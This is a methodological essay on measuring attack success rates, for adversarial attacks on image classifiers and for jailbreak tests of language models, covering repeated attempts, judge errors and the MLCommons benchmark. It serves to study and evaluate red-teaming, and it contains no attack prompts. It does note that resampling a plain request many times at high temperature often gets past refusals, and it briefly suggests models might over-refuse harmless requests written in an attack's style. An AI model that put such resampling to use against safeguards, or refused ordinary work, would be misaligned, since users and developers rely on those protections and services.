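| Norm | On CIFAR-10, an L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows an L2 distance of 1.74, over three times an L2 budget of 0.5 |
| Budget | A 40% success rate at 4/255 may be a better result than 60% at 8/255 |
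| Computation | Five restarts take five times as many passes through the network as one |

*A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis* (Carlini, 2019) describes a comparison that broke two of these conditions. Ling and colleagues had used the DEEPSEC platform to test 16 attacks against 13 defences. The attacks included LLC, a one-step attack aimed at the least-likely label, and ILLC, its stronger iterative version. DEEPSEC computed the adversarial examples on an undefended network and kept only those that fooled it, which left 134 images for LLC and 1,000 for ILLC. Against an adversarially trained network, it then reported a success rate of 39% for LLC and 16.3% for ILLC, which made the weaker attack seem more than twice as strong. These rates correspond to about 52 successes for LLC and 163 for ILLC. If the 866 images discarded for LLC had all failed, its success rate over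 1,000 images would have been about 5%.

How closely two attacks' computation must match depends on the question. Comparing how well they use each pass through the network requires giving them equal computation. To estimate robust accuracy, an attack has to run until doubling its steps no longer raises its success rate. Carlini and colleagues point out that few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

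Two defences can be compared even if they face different attacks. If one masks its gradients, running the same PGD attack on both favours that defence. A fairer comparison keeps the norm and budget the same and uses the strongest known attack on each defence.

### How a single budget can reverse a ranking

Suppose two attacks run on a network that initially classifies every test image correctly. Attack A needs an L-infinity change of between 2 and 6 brightness steps, spread evenly over the images. Attack B needs between 0 and 10, also spread evenly. Their success rates are:

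| Budget (brightness steps out of 255) | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 20% |
| 3 | 25% | 30% |
| 4 | 50% | 40% |
| 6 | 100% | 60% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |

The curves cross at a budget of about 3.3, so an evaluator who tests only at 3 will prefer attack B, and one who tests only at 4 will prefer attack A. If the threat model fixes the budget, the success rate at that budget is the right one to use. But a claim that one attack is stronger in general should be based on the whole curve for each attack.

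The curve can also show that an attack is broken. A larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows, so the success rate of a working attack should never fall as the budget grows. Carlini found that DEEPSEC reported a lower success rate on MNIST with an L-infinity budget of 0.6 than with one of 0.2.

Without a budget, attacks A and B both succeed on 100% of images, so the success rate can't distinguish them. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the mean or median distance for such attacks, or choosing a threshold and counting any larger change as a failure. The mean distance is 4 steps for attack A and 5 for attack B.

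The mean distance is also the area under the curve of accuracy against budget. Let $d_i$ be the smallest change the attack finds for image $i$, or zero if the classifier is already wrong. The image adds 1 to the number of correct answers at every budget below $d_i$ and nothing above it, so

$$\int_0^\infty A_{\text{attack}}(\epsilon)\,d\epsilon = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i d_i.$$

Comparing attacks by mean distance only works if each attack eventually succeeds on every image. If attack A failed on the harder half of the images and the evaluator left those out, its mean distance would fall from 4 steps to 3, and the worse attack would look better.

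### The worst result for each image

Suppose a classifier labels 100 images correctly, and each of two attacks makes it misclassify 40 of them. Accuracy is 60% under each attack alone. If both attacks succeed on 20 of the same images, together they break 40 + 40 − 20 = 60 images, and accuracy against the pair is 40%. It would be 20% with no overlap and 60% with complete overlap.

Write $c_a(x_i) = 1$ if the classifier gives image $i$ its true label after attack $a$, and 0 otherwise. Then

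$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \min_a c_a(x_i) \;\le\; \min_a \frac{1}{N}\sum_i c_a(x_i).$$

The left side takes the worst result for each image and then averages over images, which gives 40% in the example. The right side averages over images for each attack and then picks the strongest attack, which gives 60%. Carlini and colleagues recommend the left side, though they note that the two are often very close in practice.

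The left side suits robust accuracy because one failure is enough to show that an image isn't robust. Adding another attack can lower the result but can't raise it. But all the attacks have to use the same norm and budget. Combining an L2 attack with an L-infinity attack estimates robustness to an attacker who may use either norm, which is a stricter requirement than robustness to an attacker who may use only one of them.

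The combined figure also assumes that the attacker can try both attacks and use whichever works. This is reasonable for a white-box attacker. An attacker who has one attempt and can't test it beforehand has to choose one attack in advance, and would fool the classifier on 40 of the images instead of 60.

Now suppose each image has a fixed target, and both attacks in the example aim at it. One reaches the target on 15 images and the other on 10, with five in common. The combined targeted success rate is 20%, accuracy is still 40%, and the remaining 40% of images are misclassified, but never as the target. An image classified as "truck" under one attack and "lynx" under the other counts as a targeted success if the target was "truck".

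Each image's target has to stay the same across attacks. Suppose every CIFAR-10 image can be made to take three of the nine wrong labels, and two perfect attacks each aim for a wrong label chosen at random. If both attacks use the same target for each image, their combined success rate is 33%. If they draw targets separately and an image counts when either attack succeeds, the rate rises to 56% because each image gets a second random target, not because the search is better.

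### The dispute over DEEPSEC's averages

DEEPSEC compared defences by their average accuracy over all attacks. In the 100-image example, this average is 60%. Adding a third attack that succeeds on only five images, all among the 60 already broken, would raise the average to 72% but leave the image-by-image figure at 40%.

On CIFAR-10, DEEPSEC's average favoured NAT, a form of adversarial training that earlier tests had found less robust than the method of Mądry and colleagues. Averaging may not be the only reason, because Carlini also found that DEEPSEC had trained its version of their method for 20 passes through the data instead of 83, on too small a network and with unaltered images mixed in.

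The average also combined different norms, weighting L-infinity attacks at 50%, L2 attacks at 45% and attacks that limit the number of changed pixels at 5%. A defence with 20% accuracy under L-infinity attacks and 100% under the other two would score 60%. This score doesn't describe the risk from any attacker, because no attacker picks a norm at random with these probabilities.

DEEPSEC's developers defended averaging across attacks in a discussion that Carlini had opened on the project's GitHub page, *Paper uses averages instead of the minimum for security analysis* (2019). They agreed that security is a worst-case guarantee, but argued that in practice it is often relative or statistical. People consider Windows 10 more secure than Windows XP, for example, although neither withstands every attack. Carlini answered that worst-case accuracy already allows for degrees of security. On CIFAR-10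 with an L-infinity budget of 0.031, worst-case accuracy was about 45% for Mądry and colleagues' network and 9% for another defence, PixelDefend. Comparisons like the Windows one therefore don't seem to require an average. An average would make sense if its weights reflected how often real attackers used each method, but DEEPSEC's weights weren't based on such data.

In another discussion, *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner* (2019), Carlini objected that DEEPSEC had never attacked the defended networks directly. The developers replied that the paper stated this assumption, that an adaptive attack depends on the attacker's skill, and that nobody can prove a given one is the best. That is true, but an attack that ignores the defence is likely to overestimate robust accuracy by more than an adaptive one. A conference speaker had already quoted the paper as evidence that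 defences work against white-box attacks, so Carlini asked the developers to say their results applied only to transfer attacks.

### AttackBench's optimality score

AttackBench compares attacks over the whole range of perturbation budgets while limiting their computation. Cinà and colleagues used it to test 102 implementations of about 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks. They ran every attack without a target except the targeted version of APGD, which they still scored as an untargeted attack.

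Each attack may make up to 2,000 passes per image, counting forward and backward passes separately, which is enough for 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. A wrapper around the network counts the passes. After the limit, it returns the correct prediction and a gradient of zero, so the attack can't make further progress. The wrapper also records the smallest successful change, since some implementations return their last attempt instead of their best one.

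For attacks that need a perturbation budget in advance, such as PGD, AttackBench doubles the budget after a failure and halves it after a success, then narrows the range. It makes ten tries, which leaves PGD roughly 100 steps for each.

AttackBench then takes the smallest change that any attack found for each image and treats these as the results of one combined attack. Let $\epsilon_0$ be the smallest budget at which the combined attack reduces accuracy to zero. Write $S_a$ for the area under attack $a$'s accuracy curve from 0 to $\epsilon_0$, and $S_*$ for the same area under the combined attack's curve. The optimality score is

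$$\frac{A_{\text{clean}}\,\epsilon_0 - S_a}{A_{\text{clean}}\,\epsilon_0 - S_*}.$$

An attack that never succeeds leaves accuracy at its clean value throughout, so its area is $A_{\text{clean}}\,\epsilon_0$ and its score is 0. An attack that matches the best known change on every image scores 1. The final score is the average over networks.

The score depends on which other attacks are in the benchmark. If the same images are hardest for both attacks A and B, the combined attack reaches zero accuracy at a budget of 6, its area is 3.67, and the scores are 86% for A and 77% for B. If instead the hardest images for A are the easiest for B, neither attack's own curve changes, but the combined attack reaches zero at about 4.3 and its area is 2.71. A then scores 42% and B 58%. The ranking reverses because the score excludes budgets above 4.3, where A has most of its advantage. For the same reason,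 adding a new attack could change the order of two existing ones.

No attack scored 100% in the tests, so combining attacks still found smaller changes than any single attack did. For L-infinity changes on CIFAR-10, the targeted and untargeted versions of APGD scored almost the same, at 97.6% and 97.5%. For L1 changes, where the distance is the sum of the changes to all values, the targeted version scored lower, at 85.4% against 90.9%. The targeted version has to share a limited number of passes among many labels, which may explain why targeting helps less here than in tests with more computation.

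The 90.9% was for the APGD developers' own code, while the version in ART, a widely used software library, scored only 26%. ART starts the attack from five random points by default, while the original starts from one. The extra starts used up the 2,000 passes before the attack had tried smaller budgets. With no limit on the size of the change, ART's version still succeeded on 98.8% of images, compared with 100% for the original, so that success rate would have shown almost none of the difference. A higher limit on computation might also shrink the gap in the optimality score.

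An attack's original code isn't always better than a reimplementation. On ImageNet, the original APGD, which used cross-entropy loss, scored 39.1% for L-infinity changes, while the version in the AdvLib library, which used the DLR loss, scored 97%. Carlini had found a similar problem in DEEPSEC, where the fast gradient sign method succeeded on 30.4% of MNIST images, while his own implementation reached 66% on the same network. In their later summary of AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues advise evaluators to check an attack's code before relying on it.

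AttackBench also shows why the unlimited success rate is a useful check. The Foolbox library's version of the boundary-following attack by Brendel and colleagues succeeded on only 5% of images against the undefended CIFAR-10 network under the L1 norm. Such a network misclassifies about 5% of unaltered images, and AttackBench counts those mistakes as successes. The attack made no backward passes, so it probably never got past the search for a starting image.

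### Two ways to combine attacks

Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, also rank attacks by the area between accuracy curves, but they combine the attacks differently. They split eight known attacks into interchangeable parts: four losses, three rules for weighting the input values, three norms, four optimizers, an optional random start and an optional change of variables. These parts combine into 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 576 attacks, 568 of them new. They tested the attacks on seven datasets, with and without adversarial training.

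Their reference is the Pareto Ensemble Attack, which at each budget has the lowest accuracy that any single attack reaches, so its curve is the lower envelope of the individual curves. At a budget where the two attacks in the 100-image example each leave 60% accuracy, the envelope is also at 60%, while taking the worst result for each image gives 40%. For attacks A and B, the area under the envelope is always 3.67, but the area from the image-by-image method ranges from 2.71 to 3.67, depending on how much the attacks' hard images overlap.

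Cinà and colleagues' summary also calls AttackBench's combined curve a lower envelope, although AttackBench takes the smallest change for each image. Only this image-by-image method gives the tightest estimate of robust accuracy that the tested attacks allow. The lower envelope is better for judging how much an attacker loses by using one attack at every budget instead of switching to the best one for each. Sheatsley and colleagues describe the lower envelope as an upper bound on attack performance, but it bounds only the attacks they tested, and a new attack could do better.

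Sheatsley and colleagues compare attacks by how much computation they need as well as by the size of the perturbation. Some attacks need to know how every input value affects every label's logit, so their computation grows with the number of labels. An attack that finds slightly smaller changes may therefore rank lower once computation is counted. They found that the ranking depended heavily on the dataset, the threat model and whether the network had adversarial training, which is a reason to be cautious about naming a single best attack.

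### How much of a difference is chance?

Test images are a sample, so two success rates can differ by luck. If an attack succeeds on a share $p$ of $n$ randomly drawn images, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

When an attack succeeds on 50% of 1,000 images, the standard error of its success rate is 1.6 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval extends about 3.1 points either way. Halving that margin requires four times as many images. If two attacks are tested on separate samples of 1,000 images each, the margin for the difference between their success rates is about 4.4 points.

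Running both attacks on the same images usually gives a sharper comparison, because only the images on which their results differ can favour one attack. Let $b$ be the number of images that only attack A fools and $c$ the number that only attack B fools. The difference between the success rates is $(c-b)/n$, with a standard error of

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(c-b)^2}{n}}.$$

Suppose attack A fools 500 of 1,000 images and attack B fools 530, with 480 in common. Then A alone fools $b = 20$ images and B alone fools $c = 50$. The difference is 3 points with a margin of about 1.6, so attack B is probably stronger. If the same two rates had come from separate samples, the margin would have been 4.4 points, too large to tell which attack is stronger. An evaluator can also test the 70 images that only one attack fools. If the attacks were equally strong, a split at least as uneven as 50 to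 20 would occur less than once in 1,000 experiments.

Pairing helps because attacks tend to succeed on the same vulnerable images. If their successes were unrelated, the two attacks would have different results on about 500 images, and the margin would again be 4.4 points. A paired test requires the results for each image, so published success rates alone aren't enough, even when both attacks used the same images.

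These margins are unreliable for the very low rates common in targeted attacks on ImageNet. For example, attacks on the denoising network that Qin and colleagues trained succeeded 4 times in 1,000 attempts, which is compatible with a true rate between about 0.1% and 1.0%. Even if an attack never succeeds in 1,000 attempts, the true rate could be as high as 0.3%.

Results can also vary from run to run. When Carlini ran DEEPSEC's implementation of the fast gradient sign method 16 times, the success rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. If each run used 1,000 images, random sampling of the images would account for a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. If two attacks each had a standard deviation of 6.8 points, their success rates would have to differ by about 19 points for a single run of each to distinguish them. To compare the attacks, an evaluator can average several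 runs of each. To estimate a fixed network's robust accuracy, the evaluator should keep the network's worst result on each image over all the runs.

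## What becomes of the success rate when the system is a language model?

A language model returns free text, so there is no fixed list of labels and usually no single correct answer. An evaluator has to decide which texts count as successes before calculating a success rate. A person can do this, but evaluators mostly use a program called a judge, which takes the request and response and returns a verdict. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) contrasts this with classification, where an evaluator can assess robustness directly.

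Most of this research concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. The evaluator starts with a list of harmful requests, applies an attack to each one and counts the successes.

The distinction between targeted and untargeted attacks carries over only loosely to language models. An attacker who wants the model to output one prescribed sentence has something like a targeted goal, and the evaluator can check for that sentence without a judge. An attacker who would accept any answer that breaks the developer's rules has something like an untargeted goal. Most jailbreak tests fall in between, because the response has to help with the particular request but can be worded in many ways. The acceptable responses form a set, like the sets of useful labels that Lin and colleagues studied, except that nobody can list every text in it.

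Suppose a model answers 1,000 attacked requests. It refuses 700, gives harmless or irrelevant answers to 180, and breaks the rules on the other 120, including 20 answers that contain a sentence the attacker prescribed. The success rate is 2% if only answers containing that sentence count as successes, 12% if all rule-breaking answers count, and 30% if everything except a refusal counts.

None of these rates measures how well the model handles ordinary requests. As with a classifier that may refuse to answer, the evaluator also has to measure accuracy and unnecessary refusals. For a language model, this requires a separate set of ordinary requests.

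Robust accuracy has no practical counterpart for language models because no norm defines which prompts an attacker may use. The threat model instead has to specify what access the attacker has and how many attempts they may make.

### Repeated attempts

The term "attack success rate" suggests a share of attacks, but as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out, it is usually a share of requests. Many evaluators let the attack try each request several times and count one success as enough. If every attempt has an independent chance $p$ of working, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

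$$1 - (1-p)^K.$$

If an attack has a 2% chance of success per attempt, the probability that at least one of 50 independent attempts succeeds is $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 64%. The same attack gets a higher success rate only because the evaluator allowed more attempts.

The calculation assumes that every request has the same 2% chance. If 2% of requests always succeeded and the rest never did, the average per attempt would still be 2%, but the success rate after 50 attempts would be only 2%. Real requests fall somewhere between these extremes. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe how the chances vary across requests with a Beta distribution, a family of distributions over values between 0 and 1. With parameters 1 and 49, the distribution also averages 2%, and at least one of 50 attempts succeeds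 on about 51% of requests. With 100 samples, their method predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with a mean absolute error of 1.66, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

Chouldechova and colleagues use repeated attempts to explain when two success rates can be compared. They treat each rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on what counts as success, which requests the attacker might make and the conditions of the attack. A comparison is meaningful if the two probabilities are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and each reported rate measures its own probability accurately (measurement validity). In a drug trial, comparing two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one would lack conceptual coherence, no matter how many patients were enrolled.

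Their main example of a mismatched comparison comes from a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, who reported that their method succeeded on 89% of requests to Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, while an earlier method succeeded on 31%. But the new method generated 392 responses per request, eight under each of 49 output settings, and needed only one to succeed. The earlier method generated only one. A request with a 1% chance of success on each try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the two rates don't show which method is more effective.

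To measure the effect of the output settings themselves, Chouldechova and colleagues generated 49 responses to each of 100 requests under every setting. The success rate for a single response stayed at about 20%, except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random a model's output is). But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many of the requests that had almost never succeeded gained a small chance of success, while others became less likely to succeed. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average, but a small chance of success per response adds up over 49 responses.

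Repeating a plain request can therefore succeed nearly as often as a sophisticated attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a very high temperature, and 83% succeeded at least once. An earlier study tested 17 jailbreak methods on the same requests, allowing about 50 attempts. The best method succeeded on 88% of requests to this model, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, a new method that gets 50 attempts should at least beat 50 repetitions of the plain request.

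The number of attempts can also change which attack looks better. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested two methods on Vicuna-7B, an open-weight model. In the original set-up, the first method could generate up to 25 responses per request and the second only one, and the first led by 32 percentage points. When both could generate at most five, the first trailed by 50 points. The new set-up also cut the first method's parallel searches from five to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

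An evaluator who tests an attack in only one configuration can miss part of the threat, even with many attempts. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that for two families of attack, the best single configuration failed on some requests that succeeded under other configurations. A defender would want to count every request that succeeds under any configuration, just as an evaluator of classifiers keeps the worst result for each image.

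### Requests that aren't harmful

A success rate also depends on whether the requests on the list are really harmful. In the study of 17 methods, between 31% and 52% of the unaltered requests succeeded on the first try, depending on the model, and in some categories 80% or more did. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found many that a model could answer without violating any reasonable reading of the rules, such as a question about how adult content creators manage their online presence. The high rates therefore don't necessarily mean that the models are very unsafe.

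They also compared the ten requests about political activities with the usage policy that OpenAI probably had in force at the time. Answering would clearly have broken the policy in one case, seven cases were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. Several requests only asked whether the model could do something, so it could answer "yes" without doing it. The earlier study reported a success rate of over 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and presented it as a failure to enforce OpenAI's rules, but the requests don't support that conclusion.

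### How judge errors change the rate

Nguyen and colleagues applied three judges to eight attack methods, using 50 requests and three open-weight models. The first judge counts any response that contains none of the phrases on a list of refusals. The second is a classifier trained on human preferences between answers. The third is a language model, Qwen3-30B, that follows a published scoring guide called StrongREJECT. It decides whether the response is a refusal ($r = 1$) or not ($r = 0$), and rates how specific ($s$) and how convincing ($c$) it is from 1 to 5. The score is

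$$(1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8},$$

and anything above 0.5 counts as a success. An answer that scores 3 on both scales gets exactly 0.5 and fails, while one with a 3 and a 4 gets 0.625 and passes.

One attack method succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) according to the list of phrases, 94 (62.7%) according to the classifier and 4 (2.7%) according to the scoring guide. It ranked first of the eight methods under the list and the classifier, but last under the scoring guide. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the responses and found that 31 merely restated the request, without refusing it or helping the attacker.

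For another method, the scoring guide was more lenient than the classifier, giving a success rate of 37.3% rather than 0%. Without human labels for the same responses, we can't tell which judge is wrong. Part of the disagreement may also come from how the evaluators chose among several responses to one request, which differed between judges.

The effect of known error rates is easier to calculate. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, TPR (the true positive rate) the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes, and FPR (the false positive rate) the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. For one response per request, Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected reported rate as

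$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

Suppose an attack truly succeeds 5% of the time, and the judge correctly labels 90% of successes and 90% of failures. Out of 1,000 responses, 50 are successes, and the judge counts 45 of them. It also counts 95 of the 950 failures as successes. The reported rate is therefore 14%, nearly three times the true rate, and about two-thirds of the reported successes are false.

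The same judge would hide much of the benefit of a good defence. If a defence halved the true rate from 5% to 2.5%, the reported rate would fall only from 14% to 12%. An evaluator who knows the judge's TPR and FPR can correct for this by subtracting FPR from the reported rate and dividing by TPR − FPR. For the reported 14%, that gives 0.04/0.8, or the true 5%.

Repeated attempts make false positives worse. If a model gives 50 harmless answers to a request and the judge independently flags each with probability 10%, the chance that it flags at least one is 99.5%, so almost every request would count as a success. Judges disagreed widely when Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B Chat the same 50 unaltered requests 100 times each. The success rate was 100% according to the list of refusal phrases and 50% according to the scoring guide, and some of the responses were incoherent or off-topic.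 With one response per request, all three judges had given 0%. If the guide's verdicts are even roughly right, a single refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing.

Judge errors can also make two equally safe systems appear to differ. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed on both systems 50% of the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the reported success rates are 46% and 60%. It follows that the judge detects 76% of successful attacks on the first system and counts 16% of failed ones as successes, compared with 90% and 30% for the second. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the judge's errors separately for each system and attack method.

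They also cite a real example from 2024, in which changing the judge reversed which of two Anthropic models had the higher attack success rate. With a rule-based judge, the same attack had a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a judge based on ChatGPT, the rates were 64% and 36%.

### Requiring success every time

An evaluator can instead require every attempt to succeed, as Athalye and colleagues did when they attacked randomised defences. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, all $k$ succeed with probability $p^k$.

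In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) apply this stricter rule to the judge's verdicts, and count a success only if all $k$ verdicts are "harmful". To show the effect of randomness in the judge, they consider ten responses. Seven are clearly harmful, and the other three are borderline responses that the judge calls harmful half of the time. With one verdict per response, the success rate averages 85% but can be anywhere from 70% to 100%. With ten verdicts per response, requiring all ten to be harmful lowers the rate to about 70%, while requiring only one would raise it to nearly 100%.

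They tested four attacks on five open-weight models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, using two versions of Llama Guard, a safety classifier, as judges. The stricter rule, which used ten verdicts instead of one, lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations tested. One attack fell from 96% to 80%. The ranking of the attacks stayed the same.

When Monteuuis and colleagues set the judge's temperature to zero, which makes its verdicts repeatable, the success rate was the same for one verdict and for ten. The drop therefore came from the judge changing its verdicts, not from the attacked model changing its answers. The researchers present the stricter rule as a test of whether a jailbreak works consistently, but here it mostly measured the judge's consistency.

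The judge's temperature had an even larger effect than the number of verdicts. With ten verdicts required, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 reduced one attack's success rate from 86% to 32%. A temperature of 0 removes this variation, but the judge can still repeat the same wrong verdict.

Monteuuis and colleagues also applied the rule during the search for prompts. Keeping a prompt only after ten harmful verdicts in a row, instead of one, raised the final success rate under ten verdicts by 12 to 30 points. A published rate can therefore depend on the judge both when prompts are selected and when they are scored. The size of these effects is uncertain for other systems because the tests covered only open-weight models and one type of judge, and some used just ten requests.

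Setting the attacked model's temperature to zero doesn't guarantee repeatable answers either. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 ordinary questions ten times each to two commercial models at temperature zero. The answers matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### The MLCommons benchmark

MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, compares each model's answers to harmful requests with and without an attack. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent eight open-weight models 264 requests, 24 in each of 11 categories of harm, first as written and then altered by known attacks. They reported results for 11 attacks and left out a twelfth because the judge couldn't score it properly.

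The judge, a group of language models, scores each response from 0 to 2 on whether it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable and on whether it helps someone carry it out. In most categories, a 2 on either scale makes the response unsafe. For privacy and sexual content, only the second scale counts. The benchmark then calculates

$$\text{baseline unsafe-response rate} = \frac{\text{unsafe responses to unaltered requests}}{\text{all scored responses to unaltered requests}},$$

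$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{unsafe responses to attacked requests}}{\text{all scored responses to attacked requests}}.$$

Maple and colleagues define the Resilience Gap as the attack success rate minus the baseline rate. Their success rate is the share of responses in which an attack succeeds, rather than the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeds, so trying more attacks doesn't by itself raise it. It also doesn't measure how often an attacker who could try several attacks on one request would succeed.

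Over all models and categories, the baseline rate was 11.08% and the attack success rate 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 points. The categories differed widely:

| Category | Unaltered requests | Attacked requests | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | 9.57 |
| Intellectual property | 14.06% | 22.66% | 8.60 |
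| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |

Violent crimes and sexual content have similar attack success rates but different baselines. The attacks caused nearly all of the unsafe answers about violent crimes, whereas the models gave unsafe answers about sexual content even without an attack. The baseline figures are less precise than they look, since 1.56% is only 3 of 192 responses. They also don't estimate how often the models give unsafe answers in everyday use, because Maple and colleagues selected requests that had drawn an unsafe answer from at least two of 12 models in a screening test.

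The average also hides large differences between models. The three models with at most 31 billion parameters had a mean gap of about 21 points, which implies a mean of roughly zero for the five larger ones. Three of those five, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave unsafe answers less often under attack than without one. The models may have failed to understand some of the altered requests, or the judge may have misread their answers. The models may also have recognised the attacks from how the requests were written and refused for that reason. In that case, they might refuse harmless requests written in the same style, which is one reason Maple and colleagues want these scores read together with measures of capability.

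Judge error is the biggest problem in interpreting the results. On 859 responses labelled by people, the judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. At these error rates, it would flag at least 37.9% of responses in the benchmark, even for a perfectly safe model. It flagged only 18.65% under attack, so it must have wrongly flagged a much smaller share of safe responses there. An evaluator therefore can't use the measured error rates to correct the benchmark results. The human labels are also uncertain, because nine people rated the first 40 responses but only one person rated each of the rest.

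Subtracting the baseline removes only part of the judge's error. If the error rates are the same with and without an attack, the reported gap is the true gap multiplied by TPR − FPR, which makes it look smaller. If the error rates differ, judge error alone can produce a gap. Suppose 5% of responses are unsafe in both conditions, and the judge detects all of them but also wrongly flags 5% of safe answers to unaltered requests and 13% of safe answers to attacked requests. The reported gap would then be 7.6 points, almost exactly the published average, although the attacks had no effect. Judge error is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because it would also have to vary enough to produce a gap of 21 points on the smaller models and negative gaps on three larger ones. Maple and colleagues warn that the errors may vary between systems and conditions, and advise against treating the unsafe-response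 rates as precise.
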